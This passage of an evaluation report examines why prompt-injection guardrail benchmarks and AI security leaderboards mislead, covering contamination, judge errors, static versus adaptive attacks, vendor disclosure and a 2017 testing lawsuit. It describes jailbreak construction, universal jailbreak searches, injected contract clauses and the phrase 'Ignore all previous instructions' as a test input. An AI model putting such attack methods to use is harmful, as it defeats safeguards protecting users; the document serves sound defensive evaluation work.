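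The software that runs and scores a test can distort results more than wrong labels do. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight suites with 48,662 questions, using ten language models. These suites test what models know about cybersecurity, not how well they resist attack, but the scoring software can fail in the same ways. One suite stopped each answer at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it answered because it writes out its reasoning first. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

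Berriche and colleagues list 15 recurring faults of this sort, most of which affect some models far more than others. For example, using different rules to extract an answer from a model's output changed the median affected model's score by 1.3 points and one model's score by 79.7. Such uneven effects can change how models rank. When the researchers standardised the prompts, settings and answer extraction, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one suite.

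An automatic judge can also distort comparisons when its error rates differ between products, a problem that Chouldechova and colleagues analyse mathematically. Let *α* be the true attack success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge detects, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*). Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against product A and 12% against product B, and the judge detects 90% of real successes for both. If A's refusals tend to repeat the attacker's request, the judge might count 10% of failed attacks on A as successes, compared with 2% of those on B. The measured rates are then 18% for A and 12.6% for B, so the safer product looks worse.

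The same paper criticises suites whose requests are not really forbidden. One team had reported that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) succeeded more than 80% of the time on requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading and point out that baseline success rates are often very high. If a model answers a request without a jailbreak, answering it with one is no evidence that the jailbreak worked.

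### Test material in the training data

A product can also score well on a suite because its developers trained it on the same material, a problem known as contamination. OpenZeppelin raised this about EVMBench, which draws mainly on public audit reports from 2024 and 2025. Two of the top-scoring models had training data running to May and August 2025, which probably included many of the reports. EVMBench switches off web access during the test, but this does not remove what a model has already learned. OpenZeppelin based its argument only on dates and did not show that any model had memorised a report.

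*Gate AI* (2026), a product's own benchmark report, makes a similar point about guardrails. It says that public injection datasets "almost certainly appear in the pretraining data" of any modern detector built on a large language model, and treats this as "a property of the field" rather than a caveat about any one product. However, the evidence suggests that contamination helps some products more than others, which would make comparisons between them unfair.

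The best evidence comes from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which tested fifteen detectors, the small classifiers that many guardrails use to screen tool outputs. To get harmless outputs, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model. He then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every output that changed as injected. He also tested the detectors on BIPIA, an older suite of emails, tables and programming questions with attacks inserted. For each detector and suite, he set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts and measured the share of attacks it caught.

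PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, far more than any other detector, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. He notes that an earlier comparison of nine guardrails had relied on BIPIA to conclude that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively.

Training on an attack did not always help a detector catch it, however. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short standalone prompts. When Liu hid all 62 in τ-bench tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. He concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training data in form. A check that looks only for repeated attack strings could therefore overstate the effect of training overlap in one suite and miss it in another. Liu could audit the training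 data of only two detectors, because the other developers had not published enough, and his search would have missed reworded copies.

Contamination can also have little effect. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its guardrail had been trained on part of S-Eval, one of the paper's test suites. Removing the affected category lowered the share of attacks the guardrail caught from 80.6% to 78.4%, and two rivals that had been ahead stayed ahead. Some of that fall may be unrelated to contamination, because the removed category was a single family of attacks that the guardrail caught 99.6% of the time. The paper acknowledges that it could correct only its own product's scores. A clean comparison would also have required the rivals' training data.

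### Results that do not carry over to new data

Developers usually set some examples aside so that they don't test a detector on the ones it was trained on. But if the training and test examples come from the same collections, the detector may learn to recognise the collection instead of the attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates scores, using 18 combined datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Several datasets contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so a detector that learned what ordinary office emails look like could mark them all as safe without knowing anything about attacks.

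Fomin reported results as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. With an ordinary split, a detector built on the model Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.996. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained the detector on the others and tested it on the missing one. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means that the detector scored the harmless text higher than the attack in about 88 of every 1,000 pairs, up from about 4.

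For detectors built on three other models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results on individual datasets varied more. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. When InjecAgent was held out, the detector built on Llama caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, and one built on a small Qwen model caught none.

Fomin's partial explanation is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified a text's source dataset 96.6% of the time. But removing the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and he does not claim that they cause the drop. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and most of his results concern detectors he trained himself, which read a model's internal activity. The results show how far an ordinary split can inflate a score, but they don't measure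 the inflation in any particular vendor's score.

Liu compared how the suites rank detectors using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of detectors the same way, −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways, and about 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ was 0.01, so a detector's lead over another on BIPIA didn't help predict which would do better on AgentDojo. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which both use tool outputs, it was 0.28, meaning they agreed on roughly 64% of pairs. These suites fail the test of convergent validity, at least as measures of a general ability to detect injections.

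False positive rates were more consistent, with a τ of 0.67 between the two agent suites, but they varied widely among products. At its default setting, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, enough to interrupt 69% of the tasks, whereas Horizon-Labs flagged none. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

The contract test, *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, included many of the same products and used 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones. To measure detection, the researchers inserted nine kinds of hostile instruction into 60 contracts from each collection, making 540 poisoned documents per collection. The table gives the share of attacks that each of five guardrails caught in Liu's tests and on the public contracts, with each threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%.

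| Guardrail | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Public contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 31.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 36.0% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 23.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 23.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 2.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 31.5% |

On the public contracts, Horizon-Labs caught one more document than PIGuard out of 540. On the private contracts, Horizon-Labs caught 38.0% and PIGuard 4.6%, although the inserted instructions were the same. Horizon-Labs did not maintain its low false positive rate, flagging 15% of the clean private contracts and 12% of the clean public ones at its default setting.

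The researchers concluded that none of the eleven guardrails was usable for this purpose. No guardrail beat the crude pattern-matching rule in every respect. The rule consisted of five word patterns, which the researchers had based on well-known attack phrases before scoring any contracts. It caught 22% of the attacks and flagged 0.3% of the clean private contracts and none of the clean public ones.

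The researchers used controls to help work out what the guardrails were responding to. Horizon-Labs still tended to score an edited contract above the original when the inserted clause was harmless, so part of its apparent detection skill was a reaction to the edit. The researchers also reworded instructions without changing their meaning. Putting "Ignore all previous instructions" in front raised the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's average score from 0.04 to about 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a test suite full of that phrase would make the product look very good.

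The study covers only English-language US contracts and attacks that the researchers planted themselves. The researchers work for Ivo AI, which reviews contracts with AI, and they recommend a general language model with a suitable prompt as an alternative to the guardrails. Even so, the study's main finding is consistent with Liu's, which came from different data and attacks.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found that a different type of detector did best in each of four test conditions. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts and scored them by macro-F1, an average over attacks and harmless prompts that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, with a maximum of 1. Detectors based on the language model RoBERTa did best on new prompts from the training sources, scoring 0.95. A related model, DeBERTa, did best on harmful requests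 mixed with ordinary instructions, scoring 0.75. When the harmless prompts imitated the wording of attacks, a model that only counted words and word pairs scored highest, at 0.81. A hybrid detector scored highest on the largest set of injections, at 0.73.

LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf tool that runs ProtectAI v2, scored 0.45 on the prompts with imitated wording and 0.72 on the large injection set. On the large set, it came close to the hybrid's score and caught more attacks than the hybrid when the false positive rate was held at 1%. Even on that one set, which tool performs better depends on the measure.

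This variation is partly because the conditions test different things. The harmful requests in the second condition ask for dangerous content but do not try to override anyone's instructions, so a tool built to detect injections would not be expected to flag them. The word-counting model's win also looks fragile, because its score in that condition fell from 0.81 to 0.62 when the researchers added a few hand-written indicators of attack language. With so few training prompts, the results give little guidance on which method is best, but they show how easily a tester could choose a condition that suits a favoured product.

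### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Most of the audits above used static suites, in which the attacks are fixed in advance. Real attackers can change their methods when a defence stops them. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier suites for prompt injection, including AgentDojo, ASB, BIPIA and InjecAgent, and classified all of them as static. It then tested existing defences with attacks that adapted to each one, and these attacks got past many of the defences. Similarly, in CAISI's test of hijacked agents, attacks written for one model succeeded far more often than the standard ones.

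Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran a similar test on their own filter and a rival, PromptArmor, using the Slack part of AgentDojo. Standard static attacks never succeeded against their filter and succeeded 8% of the time against PromptArmor. When the researchers added stronger attacks and then adaptive ones, the total success rates rose to 30% and 75.5%, respectively. Testing with static attacks alone would therefore have missed weaknesses in both filters and most of the gap between them. Because the researchers were testing their own filter and designed the stronger attacks, the size of that gap needs independent confirmation.

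Adaptive tests make products harder to compare than static suites do, because each product faces different attacks and its score depends partly on the attacker's skill and how long they spent on it. But static suites are more informative about bad products than about good ones. A guardrail that misses most of a set of published attacks is unlikely to do better against someone trying to get past it, while one that stops them all may still fail against such an attacker. Liu therefore describes his detection rates as upper bounds.

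### Why audits rarely produce a better ranking

When an auditor repairs a test suite and reruns it, the new ranking of products still depends on the auditor's decisions. To standardise their eight suites, Berriche and colleagues had to decide how to treat unreadable answers and whether to give partial credit, and other researchers could reasonably have decided differently. They describe their software as a diagnostic tool, not "a universally correct evaluator". Nine of ten models changed places, which is evidence that the old rankings also depended on such decisions.

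Auditors make mistakes too. Berriche and colleagues looked for wrong labels among questions where most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated checker then reviewed 998 of these, confirmed 238 errors and judged 653 of the official answers to be right. An auditor who had trusted the models' majority would have introduced more errors than they removed. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five kinds of failure in its own audits of safety benchmarks, none of them visible in the numbers an audit reports. It is a case study with two models and 200 items, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

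Many auditors also have something to sell or promote. Geng and colleagues offer their own platform as a replacement for the suites they criticise, and their comparison table lists AgentDojo as not evaluating defences, although its designers tested several. This conflict of interest matters less when an auditor claims that a suite is faulty than when it claims that one product is best. A single smart contract that cancels the supposed attack can show that a label is wrong, whoever found it. To rank one guardrail above another, an auditor has to meet the full requirements for a comparative claim, and attackers have to try equally hard against both products.

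None of these audits meets that standard. Liu's results are a good reason not to choose a guardrail for an agent by its BIPIA score, because the guardrail with the highest BIPIA score caught almost nothing in AgentDojo. They are a much weaker reason to buy Horizon-Labs, which had the best results against fixed attacks in both agent suites but flagged more than one in ten clean contracts.

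## What published scorecards disclose

Auditing a test suite requires the test cases, the scoring software and often the products themselves. Buyers usually have only a table of scores and whatever the publisher has written about it, so how well they can check a ranking depends on what the publisher discloses.

Five publications show how much disclosure varies. Three rate AI models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test behind it. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, runs an LLM Security Leaderboard that Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley introduced on the company's blog. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, grades models from A to F on the site RiskRubric, and Sima (2025) outlines the method in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*. The other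 two test guardrails. At the University of Edinburgh, Palit and Woods (2025) compared seven products in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*. In *Gate AI*, the company Constellation Network tests its own guardrail, Gate.

In the table below, "not stated" means the announcement or paper does not mention the point. The publisher may still have done the work or described it on another page. For a scorecard of models, the nearest thing to a baseline run is to make each harmful request without the attack.

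| | FAR.AI | Cisco | RiskRubric | Palit and Woods | *Gate AI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's business | Nonprofit research | Security products, including for AI | Industry association | University; interests not stated | Sells the guardrail tested |
| What was tested | Four leading models with their makers' safeguards | Models without added guardrails | More than 40 models | Seven guardrail products | One guardrail; rivals' scores come from other publications |
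| Number of cases | 360 harmful requests, 1,500 attack variants | Total not stated | Over 200 adversarial and 1,000 reliability prompts per model | 379 attacks, 121 harmless prompts | 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets |
| Baseline run | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| False positives on harmless requests | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Intervals | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
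| Access to cases | On request, for approved groups | Not stated | Promised for later | Not stated | Public datasets |
| Vendors' replies | Vendors saw the report first; replies not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Date of method | With the results | With the results | With the results | With the results | With the results |

None of the five scorecards mentions a plan published before testing began, and none prints a reply from a company whose product did badly. The three model scorecards also give no results for harmless requests.

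These hand-picked examples show what a few publishers disclose, but not how common any practice is. Estimating that would take a random sample from a reasonably complete list of scorecards.

### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

Timm and colleagues tested how easily someone could get models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, or cyber attacks. They wrote 72 harmful requests for each of the five domains. A language model did most of the drafting, and outside experts reviewed half of the requests. The team built jailbreaks from 67 components, such as personas and text encodings. A program combined the components at random to make 1,000 variants, and one experienced tester assembled another 500.

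The researchers called a variant a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, they first tried each variant on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and ran the full set only on variants that had worked at least half the time. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester found 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither search found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

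Confidence intervals are easier to justify here than in most security tests because a program drew the 1,000 variants at random from a defined set of combinations. The 95% interval is about 50 to 80 universal jailbreaks for Grok, 11 to 28 for Gemini, and 0 to 4 each for Fable 5 and Sol. These results support ranking Gemini ahead of Grok, and Fable 5 and Sol ahead of Gemini, but they don't support ranking Fable 5 and Sol against each other. The results apply only to combinations of these 67 components. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

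The automated scoring makes the two zeros less reassuring than they look. Three evaluators, all built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, had to agree that an answer counted as a success. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, this system wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those error rates held for every variant, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for judge errors implies that a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for its measured success rate to reach 75%. A jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would probably have had a measured rate below 75%.

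Only one of the four models that produced the labelled answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is also in the main ranking of four. Attacks on the two older Claude and GPT models in the sample rarely succeeded, so the sample provides little evidence of how often the evaluators miss successful attacks on such models. Missed attacks could hide some weaknesses in the two leaders, but they are unlikely to explain a difference between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

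FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), goes further than the full report by claiming that the four models faced "identical conditions". In fact, Timm and colleagues tested Gemini about two weeks before the others. They limited its answers to 8,192 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, but allowed Fable 5 and Sol up to 128,000. In the first round of screening, they ran Fable 5 and Sol at medium reasoning effort because both had done well in pilot tests, and ran the other two at high effort.

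None of these settings seems to have determined the ranking. Higher effort usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have put the two leaders at a disadvantage. The shorter limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers. But FAR.AI chose a setting for particular models after seeing how they performed, and readers know this only because the full report lists the settings.

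The other overstatement is about price. According to the launch post, $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". In the full report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks found at random worked in only one domain, and even the experienced tester found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

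The corresponding figure for Fable 5 and Sol, more than $14,000, is a statistical lower bound, not an estimate of what breaking them would cost. The bound rises with the number of failed attempts, so a larger test that also had no successful attacks would have given a higher figure for the same models.

FAR.AI has a good reason to withhold its cases, because they include working methods of getting help with weapons. It offers the unredacted report to governments, AI safety institutes, model developers and established security researchers, and it sent developers a copy before publication so that they could correct errors. Less established researchers may find it harder to arrange such a review with developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that people who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies concerned. Gleave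 is FAR.AI's chief executive and a co-author of the leaderboard report.

### How Cisco and RiskRubric turn results into grades

Cisco's leaderboard gives each model a score out of 100, half for resisting single prompts and half for resisting attackers who adapt over several turns of conversation. A score of 85 or more is "Excellent", 70 to 84 "Good", 50 to 69 "Fair" and anything lower "Poor". Sambamoorthy and colleagues say that visitors can see how many prompts each type of attack involved, but their post does not give the total number of prompts or any margin of error.

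For a separate Cisco report, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran 2,006 single prompts on each of 15 commercial models and made 6,986 attempts in longer conversations. Their results show how much the equal weighting matters, because two of the models swap order between the tests. Single prompts succeeded 2.7% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 34.1% of the time against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, while attacks in conversations succeeded 24.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 7.9% of the time against Nova 2 Lite.

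Applying the leaderboard's formula to these figures gives GPT-5.4 a score of 86 ("Excellent") and Nova 2 Lite a score of 79 ("Good"). Nova 2 Lite would be ahead if conversations counted for more than about 65% of the score. Conley and Chang argue that conversations deserve attention because they are "where attackers operate", which is a reason to give them more than half the weight. Cisco does not explain in its post why it chose equal weights.

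The report's margins of error are also too narrow, because Conley and Chang treat each attempt as independent even though a conversation contains 4.8 attempts on average. Each model faced about 466 attempts in about 97 conversations. If 11% of attempts against a model succeed, treating them as independent gives a margin of ±2.9 points. If all the attempts in a conversation always had the same result, the margin would be ±6.3 points. The true figure is probably between the two. Eight of the 15 models have success rates between 7.9% and 16.2%, so their order is mostly unresolved.

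Conley and Chang warn readers not to overinterpret small differences. They also say that they did not recheck the recorded outcomes and that Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates. If Cisco selected prompts that had already worked on some of the 15 models, those models were at a disadvantage.

Differences caused by settings were larger than most differences between models. Switching on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. A buyer would learn very little from a scorecard that listed this model without stating whether reasoning was on.

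Cisco describes its tests as "fair, unbiased" because it adds no guardrails to the models. In the same post, it acknowledges that some cloud providers apply filters that customers cannot switch off, so these filters may account for part of a model's score. A disclaimer at the end states that the scores reflect only performance on the described method and do not guarantee that any model is safe. The disclaimer accurately describes what such a test can show, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "Excellent" and the promise of "objective security rankings", which most visitors will remember instead.

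Cisco also gains if buyers conclude that models need outside protection. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it uses these findings to inform its own AI Defense product. The article quotes the report's conclusion that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". Attackers sometimes succeeded against every model tested, but Conley and Chang did not test any guardrails, so their data can't show that adding one would have stopped the attacks. The report's subtitle says that models "collapse" under repeated pressure, which describes Gemini 3 Pro and non-reasoning Grok much better than the eight models against which about a sixth of attempts or fewer succeeded. Other vendors are in a similar position. F5, for instance, produces its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* with its own red-teaming product.

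RiskRubric's letter grades are even harder to interpret because they combine six categories: transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. Security covers prompt injections, jailbreaks and the execution of hostile code, while transparency covers matters such as licence terms. Sima doesn't say how the six combine into one grade, so a buyer can't tell from the announcement whether clear documentation could offset weak resistance to attack. Separate grades for each category help buyers who check them.

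The number of prompts would also make it hard to distinguish models with similar scores. A model that resists 90% of 200 attacks has a margin of error of about ±4 points, even if the attacks are a random sample. If the tester divided those prompts equally among security, privacy and safety, the margin in each category would be about ±7 points. The announcement gives no grade boundaries, but a model near any boundary could easily get a different letter grade on a second set of prompts.

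RiskRubric had already graded more than 40 models when Sima promised detailed test logs "in the coming months". The industry consortium MLCommons was more cautious with its jailbreak benchmark. It issued version 0.5 as a draft to validate the method, and left fuller comparability between systems to version 1.0. The draft also compares each system's rate of acceptable answers with and without attacks, and calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". A small gap can mean that a model resists attacks, or that it already answers harmful requests without them. Publishing both rates lets readers distinguish these cases.

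### An academic comparison of guardrails

Palit and Woods found 13 guardrail products on the market in the summer of 2024, nine of them proprietary. They tested all four open-source products but obtained results for only three of the nine proprietary ones, mainly because the other companies did not take part. Lakera gave them free access to its guardrail. Relying on voluntary participation can bias a comparison, since a company that expects to do badly has good reason to decline.

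Each product was tested on 500 prompts, 379 attacks and 121 harmless prompts, written for a translator, a financial assistant, a database tool and a general chatbot. The prompts were run on their own and then with the application's instructions, called "context", in front. The table gives the share of attacks that each product caught and the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged.

| Product | Attacks caught, prompt alone | Harmless flagged, prompt alone | Attacks caught, with context | Harmless flagged, with context |
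|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 used as a filter | 93.9% | 43.8% | 98.9% | 85.9% |
| Rebuff | 84.0% | 68.0% | Timed out | Timed out |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% | 12.3% | 56.2% | 36.3% |
| Vigil | 51.6% | 9.0% | 41.6% | 4.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 48.0% | 7.4% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% | 8.2% | 31.9% | 9.9% |
| LangKit, similarity scanner | 21.8% | 9.9% | 45.3% | 14.8% |
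| LangKit, canary scanner | 13.0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0% |

Palit and Woods name Lakera Guard and LLM Guard as the best products overall. The results with context support Lakera's ranking, since it caught more attacks than any other guardrail. Without context, its detection rate was about ten percentage points lower than LLM Guard's, but it was faster and had fewer false positives. Its false positive rate of 5.7% is based on only 121 harmless prompts, so the uncertainty interval runs from roughly 3% to 12%, which easily includes the rates of Azure and Calypso.

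LLM Guard's place among the best tools is harder to defend. The paper says the best tools have "very low" false positive rates, but LLM Guard flagged 44 of the 121 harmless prompts when context was included.

The paper also reports accuracy, the share of all 500 prompts that a product sorts correctly. Lakera had the highest accuracy of any guardrail, 74.6% with context. Attacks make up 75.8% of the prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored higher. Palit and Woods recognise this and warn against relying on accuracy alone.

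The study's "baseline" is GPT-3.5 instructed to classify prompts as malicious or harmless. Because this is effectively another guardrail, not a run with the product switched off, the study can't identify inert cases.

Two of the results for GPT-3.5 with context contradict each other. It reportedly caught 98.9% of 379 attacks, which means it missed only about four. But according to the breakdown by type of attack, it stopped none of the attacks that the researchers had written by hand, and there were far more than four of those. The error is probably in the breakdown, because the false positive and accuracy figures fit the 98.9%. It matters because Palit and Woods cite the supposed failure as a reason why companies need separate security products.

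### A vendor's test of its own guardrail

In some respects, *Gate AI* is the more careful of the two papers. Constellation reports intervals, counts false positives, and uses one threshold for its main results on all 16 datasets instead of picking the best threshold for each. At that threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless prompts. The paper also lists attacks it did not cover, including adaptive ones, and says the version customers use was trained further on internal data, so its results may differ.

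The comparison with rivals is much weaker. Constellation divided its data into five parts, trained Gate on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until it had tested Gate on every part. Gate had therefore trained on about four-fifths of each dataset before being tested on the rest. Some rivals may have trained on the same public data, but the comparison did not ensure this. When Fomin kept whole datasets out of training, his detectors' scores fell by at least 8 points. Constellation ran a similar check on Gate but based Gate's rankings on the easier five-part test.

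The paper did not run the rival products. On a public dataset from the company deepset, it reports an F1 score, which reflects both false positives and false negatives, of 88.7% for Gate and 82.3% for Lakera, each with a false positive rate of 0.7%. Lakera's figure comes from Palit and Woods, who tested products available in 2024. The paper is therefore comparing a 2026 guardrail trained on most of the dataset with a product from about two years earlier. It acknowledges that its comparisons depend on the version of Lakera that other researchers tested.

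Some of the comparisons also follow a rule that can only help Gate. To compare products at equal false positive rates, Constellation resets Gate's threshold to match a rival's published rate. For rivals other than Lakera, it tries this in order, starting with the best-scoring rival, and prints only the first comparison in which the reset improves Gate's score. If no reset improves Gate's score, it prints no equal-rate comparison with these rivals.

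On the deepset data, Gate leads its closest rival by 2.8 points at the ordinary threshold. The extra line beneath that result shows a 30.2-point lead, but that lead is over Vigil, which scored far lower than the closest rival. The paper explains the rule in a long note under the table and acknowledges that choosing a threshold on the same prompts used for scoring slightly inflates the result.

The text's summary of Gate's rankings is also selective. It lists eight first places, three second places and one third place, but omits three results in the full table, where Gate comes fourth, fifth and seventh. The seventh place is on BIPIA, the older suite of indirect injections, where Gate's F1 score was 80.2% and the leader's was 88.0%.

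Constellation also claims that Gate's average response time of 104 milliseconds is the lowest among published figures. But Palit and Woods, whose paper is one of its sources, measured 34 to 56 milliseconds for LangKit's similarity scanner. Constellation may have averaged that scanner's times with those of LangKit's slower scanner, and the two teams used different hardware, so the claim needs more explanation than the paper gives.

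### What a publisher's interest means for a result

Constellation and Cisco sell security products. FAR.AI doesn't, but it wants governments to adopt its own minimum standard for safeguards, and a large gap between models makes the need for one look more urgent.

Vendors can choose which results to publish, so an announcement that a product won a test is weak evidence on its own. The underlying data are stronger. A count of 269 attacks caught out of 379 means the same thing whoever collected it, if they followed the method they reported. To reject the result, a critic needs to find a fault that could have produced it, such as training Gate on the datasets used to rank it, and the testers' employment at Constellation isn't enough.

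A publisher's interest in the result helps a reader decide what to check first. When a vendor tests its own product, the first things to check are the decisions it could have made in its favour: which rivals to include, which versions and thresholds to use, and which results to put in the summary. In Cisco's report, the first thing to check is the step from finding that models are weak to recommending protection outside them. The same checks are worth making when a publisher has no obvious interest. Palit and Woods had no product in the comparison, but they published two figures that can't both be right.

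Results that go against a publisher's interest deserve somewhat more trust. Constellation had nothing to gain by reporting that Gate placed seventh on BIPIA. Conley and Chang reported that all three Amazon models resisted conversations better than single prompts, although this complicates their argument that repeated pressure breaks models. Such results make it less likely that the publisher removed inconvenient findings, though they don't show that the rest of a paper is reliable.

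Publishers who disclose more expose themselves to more criticism. Readers can identify the faults in FAR.AI's launch post because Timm and colleagues listed their settings and definitions, and Gate's three lower places are in Constellation's own table. RiskRubric's announcement has fewer identifiable errors mainly because it contains little that anyone can check. A buyer who only counted the known faults in each scorecard would favour the publisher that disclosed the least.

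## Disputed test results and the law on comparative claims

A vendor that believes a scorecard misrepresents its product can publish a reply or go to court. CrowdStrike, a US security company, did both in 2017, when NSS Labs was about to publish a poor score for its product. That product protected ordinary computers, not AI agents, but a guardrail vendor could make most of the same arguments.

### The 2017 test

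In April 2016, CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to run a private test of Falcon, its software for detecting and blocking attacks. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, says in Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails In Bid To Stop NSS Labs From Publishing Test Results* (2017) that the company paid $150,000 for two private tests. He complained that NSS Labs had treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. In January 2017, during talks about a third private test, NSS Labs said it also planned to include Falcon in a public comparison, and CrowdStrike declined to take part.

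NSS Labs went ahead anyway, arguing that a product good enough to sell to the public is good enough to test, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2*. CrowdStrike blocked NSS Labs' attempt to buy Falcon, so the laboratory got access through another company. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017) reports that CrowdStrike called this a "sham transaction" with a reseller and cut off the account when it found out. NSS Labs therefore never finished testing Falcon.

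CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs in Delaware on 10 February and asked the court to stop it from publishing its test results. The court refused on 13 February, and NSS Labs published the results the next day at the RSA security conference. The comparison covered products from 13 vendors. CrowdStrike's Falcon scored 74.17%, while three other new products (SentinelOne, Cylance and Invincea) scored between 99.49% and 99.79%. Falcon was one of two products that NSS Labs rated "Caution".

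The two companies disagreed about how much the interruption mattered. NSS Labs said it had not given Falcon zero for the parts it couldn't run, and that Falcon had missed several attacks before the cut-off. It acknowledged that a complete test might have led to a different rating. Leaving out the unfinished parts avoids penalising CrowdStrike for them, but it makes Falcon's score hard to compare with those of rival products, which faced attacks that Falcon did not. If Falcon would have done well on the missing attacks, its score of 74.17% was too low.

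CrowdStrike and NSS Labs also disagreed about the product's settings. In SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike responds to NSS Labs lawsuit over product testing*, CrowdStrike claims that NSS Labs had switched off all of Falcon's prevention features. Vikram Phatak, then the laboratory's chief executive, replied that Falcon had stopped some attacks, which it could not have done with all those features off. His reply is a good answer to the claim that every feature was off, but it doesn't rule out that some were.

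### Why the court allowed publication

To get a court order stopping publication before a trial, a company must show that it is likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. It must also show that the order would not hurt the other side more and that the public interest favours granting it. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (2017), the US District Court for the District of Delaware found that CrowdStrike had shown none of these.

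CrowdStrike's first claim was that NSS Labs had breached their private agreement by using confidential information in a public test. The court saw no convincing evidence that it had done so. NSS Labs might have broken a promise to return or destroy the software, but money could compensate CrowdStrike for that.

CrowdStrike also accused NSS Labs of inducing the company that supplied Falcon to break its contract. CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from sharing the product with third parties or performing "any competitive analysis". The court found no evidence that NSS Labs knew of the contract, and any breach had already happened. A third claim, for misuse of trade secrets, failed because NSS Labs had only observed how Falcon responded to attacks, and its report revealed nothing about how Falcon detected them.

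In weighing the harm to each side, the court reasoned that CrowdStrike could correct any errors publicly, while NSS Labs could hardly stay in business if every vendor that questioned its methods could block its results. The court also thought that a public argument would help buyers decide how far to trust the laboratory's future reports.

The court did not decide whether Falcon's score was accurate. It could reject CrowdStrike's claims, which were about contracts, access and secrets, without settling that question. It called the laboratory's data "likely true and legitimately obtained", but it ruled three days after CrowdStrike sued and without a full evidentiary record.

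### The retraction

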